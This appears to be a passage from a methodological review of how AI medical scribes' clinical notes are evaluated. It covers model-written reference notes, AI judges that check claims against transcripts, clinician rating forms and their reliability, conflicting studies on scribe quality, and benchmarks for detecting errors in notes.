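BeTraC offers the best evidence in favour of model references. Its main score, Concept F1, measures how closely the medical terms extracted from the candidate note match those from the Kimi-K2 reference. The organisers also used a second model, Gemma 4 31B, as a judge to split each note into separate claims and check them against the transcript. Olev and Alumäe, whose team won both tracks of the contest, compared the two sets of results for 21 submissions. Concept F1 had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the judge's rating of faithfulness and −0.93 with the rate of unsupported claims.

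These correlations are strong enough that Concept F1 probably measures more than style. But they compare whole systems, which differed widely, with the winner scoring 0.563 and the organisers' baseline 0.245. A system that misses half the conversation will score badly by any sensible standard. Olev and Alumäe add that both measures ultimately come from language models and that agreement on individual notes may be weaker.

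The pattern is less clear among the top systems. In the track for larger models, the second- and third-ranked systems nearly tied on Concept F1, at 0.544 and 0.539, but the judge rated their faithfulness at 4.81 and 4.47 out of 5.

The winning system's precision was low, with only 59% of the medical terms in its notes matching terms in the references. Most of the unmatched terms were probably also accurate, but the references had left them out or worded them differently. When the judge checked the notes against the transcripts, it found 0.08% of claims unsupported and 0.16% contradicted, or roughly one claim in 400 overall, though it will have missed some errors.

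*JYVA at BeTraC* (Dkhissi, Vielzeuf and colleagues, 2026), from another BeTraC team, reports a case in which resemblance and accuracy moved in opposite directions. The team restricted the baseline model's output, for example by limiting length and blocking repeated phrases. Concept F1 rose slightly, from 0.26 to 0.28, and the share of notes with a valid SOAP structure rose from 47% to 98.5%. But their measure of unsupported numbers, such as invented blood pressures, rose from 15% to 60%. That measure is a crude text match, so it may wrongly flag a number that the speaker said in words. Even so, the increase is a serious warning sign, and Concept F1 did not reflect it. Both measures improved greatly when the team went on to train the model, with Concept F1 rising to 0.51 and unsupported numbers falling to 7.5%.

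### Giving the reference to an AI judge

Scoring with an AI judge instead of word overlap still depends on the reference note. In MedSynth's evaluation, three AI judges received the ACI-Bench reference note, two candidate notes and a list of criteria that included hallucinations and critical omissions. They did not receive the dialogue, so they couldn't distinguish an invented fact from a true one that the reference left out.

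*When Reasoning Hurts* (Faisal, 2026) tested three models, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-E4B, on 326 consultations. Each model ran with and without its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering. A model wrote the reference notes for the 250 consultations from Omi Health's corpus, and people wrote those for the 66 from ACI-Bench and the 10 from PriMock57. Two judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma-4-E4B, saw both the dialogue and the reference note when they rated each candidate note from 1 to 5. Faisal also averaged seven automatic measures of similarity to the reference.

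The judges and the similarity measures agreed on the main results. GPT-5.4 without reasoning came first, and turning reasoning on made its notes worse. Its similarity score fell on all three collections, by 0.033 on Omi Health's, 0.063 on ACI-Bench and 0.088 on PriMock57. Its average rating fell by 0.82 points with one judge and 1.08 with the other.

Both methods used the reference, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Faisal warns that the judges' criteria may partly reward wording and structure that resemble the reference, rather than clinical quality. A fall of about a point on a five-point scale is probably too large for wording alone to explain, particularly as the judges could also read the dialogue. But the study can't separate the effect of resemblance from that of clinical quality, because no judge worked without the reference. Running the same judges again with the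 dialogue but not the reference would show how much of the penalty depends on the reference.

Another part of the study hints at how much a note's form affects its similarity score. In some runs, Faisal gave each model an example from the same collection, a different consultation with its note, as a guide to style and structure. On Omi Health's corpus, without reasoning, the example raised the score by 0.026 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.033 for Gemma-4-E4B, but by only 0.006 for GPT-5.4. It may have taught the models something useful about what belongs in a note, but it contained no information about the patient in question. The two larger gains exceed the 0.017 gap between the best and worst models without reasoning or examples.

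### LLaMA-Clinic: asking physicians to rate the reference too

In their 2024 study, Wang and colleagues had physicians rate the reference model's notes alongside the candidate's, which later work often doesn't do. Their small model, LLaMA-Clinic, started from Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Early in training, they chose between versions by their ROUGE-1 scores against Gemini's notes. They then trained the best version further on physicians' preferences.

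The final test used 40 ACI-Bench dialogues. Two internal medicine physicians and one family physician rated notes by physicians, by Gemini and by LLaMA-Clinic, without knowing who wrote each one. They scored each note for accuracy, completeness and readiness for real use, assuming a clinician would proofread it. The notes covered only the subjective part and the assessment and plan.

Gemini's notes had the highest average score on all three criteria, although Wang and colleagues say the small differences probably don't matter in practice. In 90.4% of the individual evaluations, the raters judged LLaMA-Clinic's notes "acceptable" or better on all three. For the assessment and plan, they scored its notes 0.1 points higher than the physicians' notes for readiness for use, but its overall accuracy was slightly lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that physicians may accept a small factual error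 in a note that needs less editing.

For this task, then, Gemini's notes were a reasonable target, at least as good on average as the physicians' notes. But the averages are a poor guide to the quality of any single note. One physician reviewed the possible harm from notes he had marked down for accuracy or completeness. Gemini had fewer such notes (22) than LLaMA-Clinic (31) or the physicians (39), but it also wrote the only one he thought could cause more than negligible harm. An evaluator who used that note as the standard would have penalised a safer candidate.

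The ratings also do not show that ROUGE-1 against Gemini's notes was a good measure, because the final model had learned from physicians' feedback as well, and the rating study had no group of low-ROUGE notes for comparison.

### Defensible uses of a model reference

A stronger model's note is most useful as a reference when it is scored alongside the candidate notes. Fatehi and colleagues did this by running the corpus's notes through the verifier, and Wang and colleagues did it with human raters. After up to three rounds of writing and revision, Fatehi and colleagues' small model scored 0.984 on accuracy, GPT-4.1 scored 0.992 and the reference notes scored 0.989. On completeness, the figures were 95.2%, 98.5% and 82.5%. Because all three were scored the same way, a reader can see where the candidates did worse than the reference and where they did better. In the invented consultation, this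 approach would correctly rank note A above the reference. However, the evaluator still needs an independent standard, such as the transcript or a panel of clinicians, so using a model's note as a reference saves much less money than it appears to.

A stronger model's note can also serve as a first draft for an expert to correct, as in ACI-Bench, provided the expert checks it against the transcript or a fact sheet. If there isn't enough money to correct every note, correcting a random sample would show how often the references are wrong. When two scribes' scores differ by one percentage point and 5% of the facts in the references are wrong, the ranking may depend on those errors.

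Finally, a developer can use model references to detect updates that make a working product worse (regressions). The developer keeps a fixed set of consultations and references and scores every new version of the scribe against them. The references need not be perfect, because their faults stay the same across versions. Fatehi and colleagues recommend tracking overlap in a similar way, as a guardrail that no part of the system tries to optimise. They also found that notes the verifier accepted overlapped more with the reference than those it rejected (ROUGE-1 of 0.700 versus 0.646), so a sudden drop is worth investigating. But overlap also fell when their small model's revisions added missing facts, so the developer has to check the new notes against the transcripts before deciding that the update did harm.

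## Running the expert review

Clinicians have to read some of the notes, whatever standard evaluators choose. The scores they give depend partly on who they are, what they can check and how the evaluators brief them.

### Choosing reviewers and giving them the evidence

Evaluators usually recruit clinicians from the same specialty as the notes. For *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm and colleagues at Suki recruited two reviewers in each of five specialties. The reviewers included board-certified physicians, doctors in training, and non-physician practitioners.

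Reviewers' seniority may not matter much. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), a team from the University of Wisconsin and Epic Systems found no significant difference between junior and senior physicians' ratings of 48 AI-written summaries.

Personal taste seems to matter more. In *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation*, Foo, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked three experienced Australian general practitioners (GPs) to rate notes of four simulated consultations. Each consultation had five notes, one typed by the GP and four written by commercial AI scribes. The first rater gave the GPs' notes an average of 27 out of 50, clearly lower than any scribe's average. The second gave them 46, level with one of the scribes. Foo and colleagues suspect a "like me" bias, in which raters prefer notes that resemble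 their own. For example, raters used to long consultations favoured fuller notes.

The material reviewers receive limits which errors they can find. A reviewer with only the note can spot a contradiction but not a missing allergy, and one who also has the transcript can still miss errors in the transcript. Suki's reviewers had both the transcript and the recording. The Australian raters watched a video of each consultation, so they could also see the examination.

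Even with a video, reviewers need a rule for what counts as an error. The Australian form described a note as free from hallucination if raters could verify its content against the transcript. The raters therefore marked GPs down for recording reasoning they hadn't spoken aloud. One GP's note mentioned a high body mass index when only the patient's weight had come up. Another GP, who had said only "let's get some blood tests done", listed a liver function test. The GPs would probably have scored higher on a form that allowed for clinical inference.

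Careful checking is slow. The junior physicians in Wisconsin took a median of about 11 minutes to read each summary and its source records and fill in the form. At that pace, the 388 ratings in Suki's study would take about 70 hours.

### Blinding, order and training

Reviewers who know that an AI wrote a note may look harder for made-up details, or judge it more leniently. Evaluators therefore hide who or what wrote each note, as Suki did with its "Model 1" and "Model 2" labels. Foo and colleagues didn't even tell their raters that a human wrote one of the five notes.

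A note's style can reveal its source even when the name is hidden. Suki's reviewers rated the AI notes as wordier and better organised than the specialists', so they may have learned to tell them apart. A figure caption in the paper labels the AI note Model 1 and the specialist's Model 2, which suggests the labels stayed the same throughout. If so, a reviewer who worked out the pattern on the first few visits could have applied it to the rest.

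Evaluators can reduce this risk by assigning the labels at random for each visit. They should also randomise the reading order, because reviewers know the case better by the second note and may notice an omission there that they missed in the first. If the AI note always comes second, reviewers will scrutinise it more closely. Palm and colleagues do not describe randomising the order.

Reviewers also need practice on sample notes. In Wisconsin, three senior physicians rated three example cases and used them to teach the other raters in a live session. The raters had practice days to ask questions and raise disagreements. They then rated three more cases independently, and the team checked how closely their ratings agreed before the main study began.

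Suki's paper describes no such training, and one cardiology reviewer consistently gave lower scores. This had little effect on the comparison between AI and specialist notes, because the same reviewer rated both notes from each visit. It would have skewed the comparison if one reviewer had rated the AI notes and another the specialists' notes. The cardiology scores still can't fairly be compared with those of other specialties, because this reviewer was stricter.

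### Double rating and adjudication

Having two reviewers rate each note limits the effect of one reviewer's habits, but the evaluators then have to combine the ratings. They can average scores from 1 to 5, as Suki did. For yes-or-no questions, they need a rule for handling disagreements, and the choice of rule can change the result a great deal.

Suppose two reviewers each flag 30 of 100 notes for hallucinated content, with 15 notes in common. The hallucination rate is 45% if one flag is enough to count a note, 15% if both reviewers must flag it, and 30% if the two reviewers' rates are averaged.

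An adjudicator, usually a third clinician, can settle the 30 disputed notes by checking them against the recording. If the adjudicator upholds 20 of the flags, the rate becomes 35%. But a strict adjudicator could push it close to 45% and a lenient one close to 15%, so the evaluators should publish the number of disputed notes with the final rate. Adjudication also doesn't correct errors that both reviewers missed.

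### The two main rating forms

The PDQI-9, introduced in 2012, is a form for rating notes written by people. The Wisconsin team adapted it for AI summaries of patient records as the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9). Nine stakeholders, including physicians, software developers and data scientists, revised the items over three rounds.

| Item | PDQI-9 | PDSQI-9 |
|---|---|---|
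| Up to date | The information is current | No separate item |
| Accurate | The note is true | Every statement traces back to the source records |
| Thorough | Covers everything important to the patient | Leaves out nothing that the intended reader needs |
| Useful | Relevant, with valuable information or analysis | Relevant to the intended reader, at the right level of detail |
| Organized | The structure helps the reader follow the patient's course | Groups and orders the facts logically |
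| Comprehensible | Clear and unambiguous | Plain language that the intended reader knows |
| Succinct | Brief, without repetition | Uses the fewest words possible |
| Synthesized | Shows understanding of the patient and ability to plan care | Connects facts by sound reasoning, where the case calls for it |
| Internally consistent | No part ignores or contradicts another | No separate item |
| Cited | No such item | Each statement cites its source correctly |
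| Stigmatizing | No such item | Yes or no: contains stigmatizing language |

The forms also differ in how they define the scores. On the PDQI-9, 1 means "not at all" and 5 means "extremely", and raters decide for themselves what 2, 3 and 4 mean. The PDSQI-9 describes every score. For thoroughness, a summary scores 3 if it has one pertinent omission, meaning a missing fact that should prompt somebody to act, and 1 if it has more than one. For example, leaving out a consultant's request that the family doctor order a bone scan is a pertinent omission, but if the consultant has already ordered the scan, leaving that out is only "potentially pertinent".

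Suppose the only error in a draft for the woman with the cough is that it doubles her doxycycline dose to 200 mg. A PDQI-9 rater might give it 4 for accuracy, because nineteen of the twenty facts are right. On the PDSQI-9, one major falsified or fabricated statement lowers the accuracy score to 2.

The PDSQI-9 fits scribe notes less well in other respects. Scribe notes don't usually cite their sources, so many would score 1 on the citation item. The PDSQI-9 also has no item for internal consistency, so reviewers would have to penalize contradictions within a note under other items.

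Many scribe studies use a modified PDQI-9. Suki dropped the "up to date" item and added fairness, suitability for the specialty and a yes-or-no question about hallucination. Foo and colleagues also dropped that item, and added five-point items for freedom from hallucination and freedom from bias. They warn that nobody has formally validated these two additions.

### How the PDSQI-9 performed

To test the form, the Wisconsin team used the real records of 200 patients, with three to five notes for each. GPT-4o summarised half the records, and two weaker models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B, summarised a quarter each. The team wanted a wide range of quality, so it told the weaker models to make mistakes and gave GPT-4o a random mix of good and bad instructions. Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations.

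The physicians' scores clearly separated the best summaries from the worst, but this was an easy test because the worst came from weak models instructed to write bad summaries. The level of agreement between raters is more informative. The overall reliability of the five raters' average score was 0.867, where 1 would be perfect. This implies a reliability of about 0.57 for a single physician, and a separate measure of agreement between individual raters gave 0.575.

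Agreement between individual trained raters varied greatly by item. It was highest for citations (0.765), an item that most scribe evaluations would drop, and was 0.663 for succinctness. It was much lower for thoroughness (0.421) and accuracy (0.394), the two items that matter most for safety. Agreement on comprehensibility was only 0.146, partly because nearly all the summaries were easy to read and so differed little on that item.

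As the records got longer, the summaries scored lower for thoroughness, and the raters' scores for it varied more. Reviewers may well find long consultations harder to assess too.

### Two studies that disagree about AI notes

Palm and colleagues found almost no difference in overall quality between specialists' notes (average 4.25 out of 5) and AI notes (4.20). *Rapid evaluation of artificial intelligence technology used for ambient dictation in primary care* (Reddy and colleagues, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, April 2026) reports a Veterans Health Administration (VHA) study that found human notes better in every case.

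| | Suki | VHA |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Suki's own scribe | 11 scribes from undisclosed vendors |
| Cases | 97 real visits in five specialties | Five simulated primary-care visits |
| Sound | Very poor recordings excluded | Noise, masks or accents in four visits |
| Human authors | One specialist for each specialty | 18 physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers |
| Raters | Two for each note | Six for each note, 30 in all |
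| Rating form | Modified PDQI-9 | Modified PDQI-9 |

In both studies, the human authors worked from recordings, and the raters didn't know who had written each note. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes the VHA authors, and Federal Practitioner reports that each case had three human notes and 11 AI notes.

EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes, New Study Finds* (2026) reports the scores for three of the VHA cases. The scores for the other two come from Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026), a blog's copy of a news report.

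| VHA case | Difficulty with the sound | Human notes (of 50) | AI notes (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 |
| Chest pain | Masks | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse | None reported | 38.4 | 32.8 |
| Pharmacy visit | Patient's accent | 39.6 | 36.3 |
| New patient | Both speakers' accents | 41.8 | 38.7 |

The differences in the last two cases were not statistically significant. Accounts of the back pain case also vary. Melillo (2026), who covered Reddy's conference talk, says the speakers in that case wore masks as well.

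Suki's averages come to 42.5 and 42.0 on the same 50-point scale. The VHA's five cases average 41.2 for human notes and 32.6 for AI notes. If both groups of raters used the scale similarly, the human notes were about equally good in the two studies, but the VHA's AI notes were much worse than Suki's.

Bad sound explains part of this. Without the noisy back pain case, the VHA gap shrinks from 8.6 points to 4.9. Suki had excluded recordings too poor to transcribe, so its scribe wasn't tested on the worst audio. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because the AI notes also scored 5.6 points lower in the heart failure case.

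The choice of tools probably matters too. Suki tested only its own product, while the VHA averaged results from 11, and a few weak products could have lowered that average. The VHA researchers' contracts prevented them from interpreting results for individual vendors. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues (2026) found that two scribes differed by about five points on deliberately difficult visits, averaging 38.3 and 33.1 out of 50. The specialists who had conducted the visits did the rating. The overall average of 36.2 is close to the VHA's average of 35.7 for AI notes without the back pain case.

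The raters' task may have added to the gap. Suki's reviewers compared two notes of each visit, while the VHA's raters assessed 14 notes of each case. A rater who reads 14 accounts of one conversation can see from the fuller ones what the others left out. That could help explain why thoroughness was the AI notes' worst item in the VHA study, 1.23 points behind the human notes (HealthDay, 2026), whereas Suki's reviewers put the AI notes 0.43 points ahead. Words lost in the noisy recording could have had the same effect.

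Neither group of human note-writers had a patient waiting, so their working conditions can't explain the difference between the two studies. But those conditions matter when applying the VHA result to ordinary practice, because a scribe that scores below clinicians working from a recording with no patient in the room may still do as well as a busy clinician. The Australian GPs, who typed their notes during the consultation, averaged 38 out of 50, while the four scribes averaged 40 to 45, although the overall difference was not statistically significant. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, clinicians' notes from actual appointments averaged 34.6 out of 40 and AI notes of the same appointments averaged 37.06, but there were only 18 pairs.

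The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is bad sound and weaker tools together. Running Suki's scribe on the VHA recordings, with the same raters, would help separate their effects.

### How far clinicians agree on individual errors

In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026) tested whether clinicians agree more on specific mistakes than on ratings from 1 to 5, which are partly a matter of opinion. They recruited 31 clinicians from hospitals and general practices in Flanders. Each clinician checked GPT-4o's summaries of the same 30 discharge letters, which the team at Ghent University Hospital had adapted from real records.

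The form asked 33 questions about the content of each summary, such as whether the admission date was correct. A clinician who answered no had to say whether information was missing, irrelevant or hallucinated. The clinicians answered yes 77.5% of the time. They reported missing information in 15.6% of answers, irrelevant details in 4.8% and hallucinations in 3.1%.

On a typical content question, 26 of the 31 clinicians gave the same yes-or-no answer. On medication questions, 21 or 22 did. These figures overstate the agreement, because people who mostly answer yes will often match by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians' agreement was 0.235 for hallucinations and 0.198 for missing information. If one clinician marked an item as a hallucination, a second clinician chosen at random would have done the same only about 26% of the time. For missing information,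 the figure is about 32%.

Some of the disagreement came from the instructions. The prompt asked GPT-4o to "show temporary medication", which the clinicians interpreted in different ways. Vitamin D was on one patient's admission list but not the discharge list, and the summary called it "unchanged". Only some raters considered that a hallucination. A rule for medicines that disappear from a list would have settled this before rating began.

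The Ghent team gave participants a manual, a demonstration and a question session, but many didn't follow the instructions for marking errors, and the team couldn't analyse their written explanations. The Wisconsin raters had more demanding training, in which they practised on scored examples until they agreed, though they still agreed only modestly on accuracy.

Deschepper and colleagues also report a much higher reliability, 0.945, for all the questions together. But these include 61 questions about layout, such as whether a heading was present, and most of those had an obvious answer. The reliability of the clinicians' overall rating of each summary was 0.776. If that describes the average of all 31 raters, as seems likely, one clinician's overall rating would have a reliability of only about 0.10. Many scribe notes are longer and less structured than these summaries, and it's hard to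 see why clinicians would agree more on a note of a rambling conversation.

### The objection to overall scores

Suki now argues against the PDQI-9, the form it used in 2025, which Palm and colleagues had called a validated and practical framework. Suki's *The broken ruler* (2026) describes a new test on 84 pairs of notes from two versions of its scribe. The company says two reviewers agreed on a note about as often as coin flips would, and didn't agree at all on invented or incorrect facts.

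This seems to contradict the 2025 study's reported agreement of 0.94 on hallucination. The choice of statistic may explain much of the difference. The 2025 index compares the reviewers' ratings with random answers spread over the whole scale, so it can be high even when the reviewers disagree about which notes are better. Two reviewers who always differed by one point on a five-point item would still score at least 0.75, which is high agreement by the paper's standard. Suki's 2026 post has no coefficients to compare with the earlier ones.

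A total score can also hide a wrong dose if the note is otherwise well organised and consistent, as Gupta points out in *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal*, Suki's summary of its white paper. For example, if a strict rater gives the draft with the doubled doxycycline dose 2 for accuracy and 5 on the other nine items of a ten-item form, it scores 47 out of 50. That is higher than the average human score in any of the VHA's cases.

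The total can also conflict with the reviewers' preferences. In Suki's 2025 study, the average score slightly favoured the specialists' notes, but when asked which note they preferred, reviewers chose the AI's 47% of the time and the specialist's 39%. Reviewers evidently gave some items more weight than others, whereas an average weights them all equally.

Suki has a commercial interest here, since it sells an AI scribe and is exploring its own new rubric, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality playbook*. But doubts about the PDQI-9 predate AI scribes. Suki's *Clinical Documentation in the Age of Ambient AI* (2026) cites a 2017 paper whose title calls the form "not useful" for evaluating scribes' notes in emergency medicine.

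Overall scores can capture problems that a list of errors misses, such as a note being too long, badly arranged or useless to the next doctor. They also reflect errors. In Ghent, clinicians gave higher overall ratings to summaries in which they had marked more of the content correct, while layout made no significant difference. Although one person's rating is unreliable, the average of several can be reliable enough to compare two products. The 23-point gap in the back pain case is far too wide to attribute to one strict rater.

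The best reply from the PDQI-9's defenders is that counting errors doesn't get rid of disagreement between reviewers. Suki wants evaluators to check notes sentence by sentence for specific errors, but the Ghent clinicians were already checking individual items, and they seldom marked the same ones. Any replacement for the PDQI-9 will need clear definitions, trained reviewers and adjudication just as much.

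None of these replies makes the total a good measure of safety. More raters make an average more precise, but the draft still loses only three points for the doubled dose. Evaluators can use the total to compare general quality and report accuracy separately, listing each error and the harm it could do. Federal Practitioner mentions a 2025 study of five scribe platforms, led by the clinical informatician Taylor Anderson, that took this approach and found an average of 3.0 errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm. Evaluators can also decide in advance that one confirmed error of that kind fails a note, whatever its total.

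## Scoring accuracy and logical consistency

An evaluator who wants a list of errors instead of an overall score has to check a note one statement at a time. AI judges now do much of this work, comparing each statement with the transcript to score accuracy and checking whether parts of the note contradict one another to score logical consistency.

### Checking accuracy claim by claim

Fatehi and colleagues published the scoring formulas and most of the instructions for their judge. The judge first lists the claims in each section of the note, such as a symptom, a test result or a prescription. Statements of absence like "no drug allergies" count as claims, but placeholders like "Not documented" do not. The judge groups related measurements into one claim and aims for no more than 15 claims a section, or 10 in the plan. It also skips phrases in the plan that are too vague to verify, such as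 "monitor symptoms".

In a separate step, the judge marks each claim as supported or unsupported. A claim passes if the transcript contains the same information, even in different words, so "tachycardia" is acceptable for a stated heart rate of 120. A claim that a symptom or condition is absent passes only if somebody in the consultation denied it. Inferences fail, so if a patient mentions blood pressure tablets but nobody names hypertension, listing hypertension in the note is unsupported.

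The simplest accuracy score is the share of claims that are supported. Fatehi and colleagues pool the claims from all four sections, which gives the longest section the most weight. Suppose a note contains 25 claims, and only the diagnosis, the sole claim in the assessment section, is wrong. The pooled score is 24/25, or 96%. Averaging the four section scores instead would give the same note 75%.

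A yes-or-no mark also doesn't distinguish a claim that the conversation contradicts from one that nobody discussed. The judge in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) uses three labels: supported, contradicted and not addressed. It compares claims with a clinician's summary and must treat certainty as part of the claim. If the clinician raised pneumonia only as a possibility, a note that states it as fact contradicts the summary. This rule would catch the overstated certainty that Fox and colleagues found in clinicians' own notes.

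### Deciding which unsupported claims are errors

Doctors often list relevant negatives, such as "no fever" for a patient with a sore knee, and AI scribes do the same. If nobody mentioned fever, the claim is unsupported, but few clinicians would call it a fabrication. Fatehi and colleagues therefore have the judge sort each unsupported claim into one of four categories, only two of which lower the score.

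| Category | Meaning | Example for the woman with the cough | Lowers the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate data | A wrong value, an invented finding or a contradiction | "Heart murmur" | Yes |
| Missing from transcript | Possibly true, but nobody discussed it | "No vomiting" | No |
| Clinical reasoning | A reasonable conclusion from the conversation | "Probably bacterial" | No |
| Needs review | Too little information to classify it | A drug name from a garbled passage | Yes |

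Suppose a scribe's draft for this woman records all twenty facts from the consultation. The judge splits the doxycycline prescription into three claims (drug and dose, frequency, and duration), so the twenty facts become 22 supported claims. The draft also contains "no vomiting" and "no sore throat", which nobody mentioned, and an invented heart murmur, for a total of 25 claims.

| Rule | Calculation | Accuracy |
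|---|---|---|
| Every unsupported claim is an error | 22 ÷ 25 | 88% |
| Conventional negatives are not errors | (25 − 1) ÷ 25 | 96% |

Fatehi and colleagues require 90%, so the same draft passes under their rule despite failing the stricter one. They chose the more lenient rule after looking at notes that had narrowly failed the strict one. Most of those notes had no claims in either penalised category.

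The lenient rule is sensible for vomiting, but it is dangerous when applied to "no drug allergies", which is also a conventional negative. A scribe that writes this when nobody asked has invented a fact that could hurt the patient. The categories also overlap, because "inaccurate data" and "missing from transcript" both include findings that the dialogue doesn't mention. A judge could reasonably put the heart murmur in either category, and the draft would score 96% or 100% depending on the choice.

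Fatehi and colleagues guard against this by having the judge grade each unsupported claim as critical, moderate or minor, whatever its category. A single critical claim fails the note. This safeguard depends on the judge correctly identifying which claims are dangerous.

A lenient judge can accept statements that the transcript doesn't support, as Augnito's more permissive judge did in *Beyond Literal Summarization*. It rightly accepted "lisinopril", which Augnito's strict judge had rejected because the transcript contained only the brand name, Zestril. But it also accepted "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist" because guidelines recommend it, although the doctor never said it. Fatehi and colleagues tell their note-writing models that plausible additions of this kind are fabrications. The permissive judge also accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient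 with normal vital signs, but the sample transcript contains no vital signs.

The sample note also includes a guess about how much the patient smoked. He said he had smoked for about fifteen years, but the note gives him a "15 pack-year history". A pack-year means a pack a day for a year, so the figure is right only if he smoked a pack a day. A lenient judge could easily miss this problem because the number matches the transcript.

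A judge should accept paraphrases but require a source for any added fact. Evaluators who want to excuse conventional additions can publish the scores before and after excusing them, along with a list of what they excused, so readers can see whether it includes "no vomiting" or "no drug allergies".

### Grading how serious each error is

Percentages are a poor measure of harm. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 450 notes sentence by sentence against the transcripts of 25 PriMock57 consultations. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They graded an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

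Of the 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations. Of these, 82 were fabrications, 56 were negation errors, which typically contradicted what somebody had said, and 53 involved context or cause. 84 of the 191 were major, which is nearly one for every five notes.

These figures combine 18 experiments, many of which used prompts for the team's own product, so they don't describe the error rate of any one scribe. A single experiment, in which GPT-4 extracted a list of facts before writing each note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. With one of the best prompts, GPT-4 produced only one major hallucination in 25 notes.

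A percentage score also favors longer notes. The invented heart murmur lowers the draft's score by four points if it is one of 25 claims, but by two points if it is one of 50. A scribe could raise its score by adding trivial but true statements, while the murmur could still send the patient for an unnecessary heart scan. Counting serious errors per note avoids this problem.

AI models can grade severity, but they need written definitions. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the same details without a rubric, the models' kappa was 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models reached 0.66 with a rubric. In the companion study of three commercial scribes, a physician author graded 20 items blind with the same rubric. The physician's grades matched the existing ones on 70% of the items and were never more than one grade away.

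The same physician also checked whether the flagged errors were real, and upheld 20 of the 21 that a panel of models had confirmed. But the physician apparently also accepted all nine that the panel had rejected, so the result isn't strong support for the panel. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from this whether nearly all the flagged errors are real or clinicians simply tend to agree with an error somebody shows them.

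### How well judges find wrong statements

To measure how many errors a judge catches, evaluators need texts with known errors. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) describes a public collection of 3,848 clinical texts that Microsoft and the University of Washington made for this purpose. Each text is either correct or contains one error, in the diagnosis, management, treatment, medication or the organism causing the disease.

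Annotators with medical backgrounds made most of the texts from medical exam questions by writing a right or wrong answer into the description of the patient. The other 488 are real hospital notes, and medical students added errors to half of them.

Fox and colleagues tested a judge on 156 faulty and 144 sound MEDEC texts. The judge scored each text from 0 to 10 eight times, and the team combined the scores. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 10% of the sound texts (about 14), the judge caught 80 of the 156 errors (51.3%). It had no transcripts, because MEDEC doesn't include any, and the team had turned off its extended reasoning.

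That result has to be read alongside the false-alarm rate. In another MEDEC test, Fox and colleagues compared two prompts that were identical except that one also asked whether the text was complete. The longer prompt raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%. When the team set both prompts to a 10% false-alarm rate, the judge caught the same share of errors with each, so the added question had made it flag more texts without making it better at telling faulty texts from sound ones.

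Plain accuracy, the share of texts that a judge classifies correctly, can hide the same problem. Ben Abacha and colleagues report similar accuracy for two 2024 models, 67.5% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 70.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But o1-preview caught about 95% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 62% of the sound texts, while Claude caught about 63% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 22% of the sound texts.

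More recent models did no better with the same standard prompt. In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026) report accuracies of 66.9% for GPT-5, 67.4% for Grok 4, 65.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge that flagged every text would score 51.3%, because 51.3% of the test texts contain an error.

However, the prompt made a large difference. Myles and colleagues used an automatic method in which GPT-5 repeatedly rewrote the prompt based on mistakes on training texts. GPT-5's accuracy rose to 78.5%, between the 71.6% and 79.6% that two doctors scored on part of the test set. Its accuracy on the hospital notes also rose, from 57.6% to 72.9%, although the method had used only the exam-based texts. Some of the gain may come from a better balance between missed errors and false alarms, which accuracy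 alone can't show. All four commercial models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

*MedErrBench* (2026) points out that MEDEC covers only one language and a narrow range of errors. MEDEC's errors all concern diagnosis, treatment and similar matters, so they don't include, for example, invented examinations or altered smoking histories.

Fox and colleagues also tested judges that did have the transcript, on 202 notes with added or altered content. They compared the judge's score for each faulty note with its score for a correct version of the same note. Across eight judge designs, the faulty note scored lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. These figures are encouraging, but in ordinary use there is no correct version to compare the note with.

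### Errors that a judge can catch without the transcript

A judge can find many MEDEC errors without a source because they conflict with the rest of the text. In one example, a young man collapses while playing baseball, and the text gives the diagnosis as aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. A reader who knows that aortic stenosis normally causes a heart murmur can tell this is wrong, because the text says he has none. The other findings point to the correct diagnosis, a thickened heart muscle. In the hospital notes, Ben Abacha and colleagues required every planted error to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

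A scribe's errors often leave no such evidence. If the draft for the woman with the cough says that she stopped smoking two years ago instead of ten, or gives her temperature as 38.6 °C instead of 38.2 °C, nothing else in the note conflicts with it. Even a knowledgeable reader could miss the doubled doxycycline dose, because doctors do sometimes prescribe 200 mg. Two commercial scribes made real errors of this kind when they recorded physical examinations after telephone consultations. A normal examination looks ordinary to someone who doesn't know that the consultation took place by phone.

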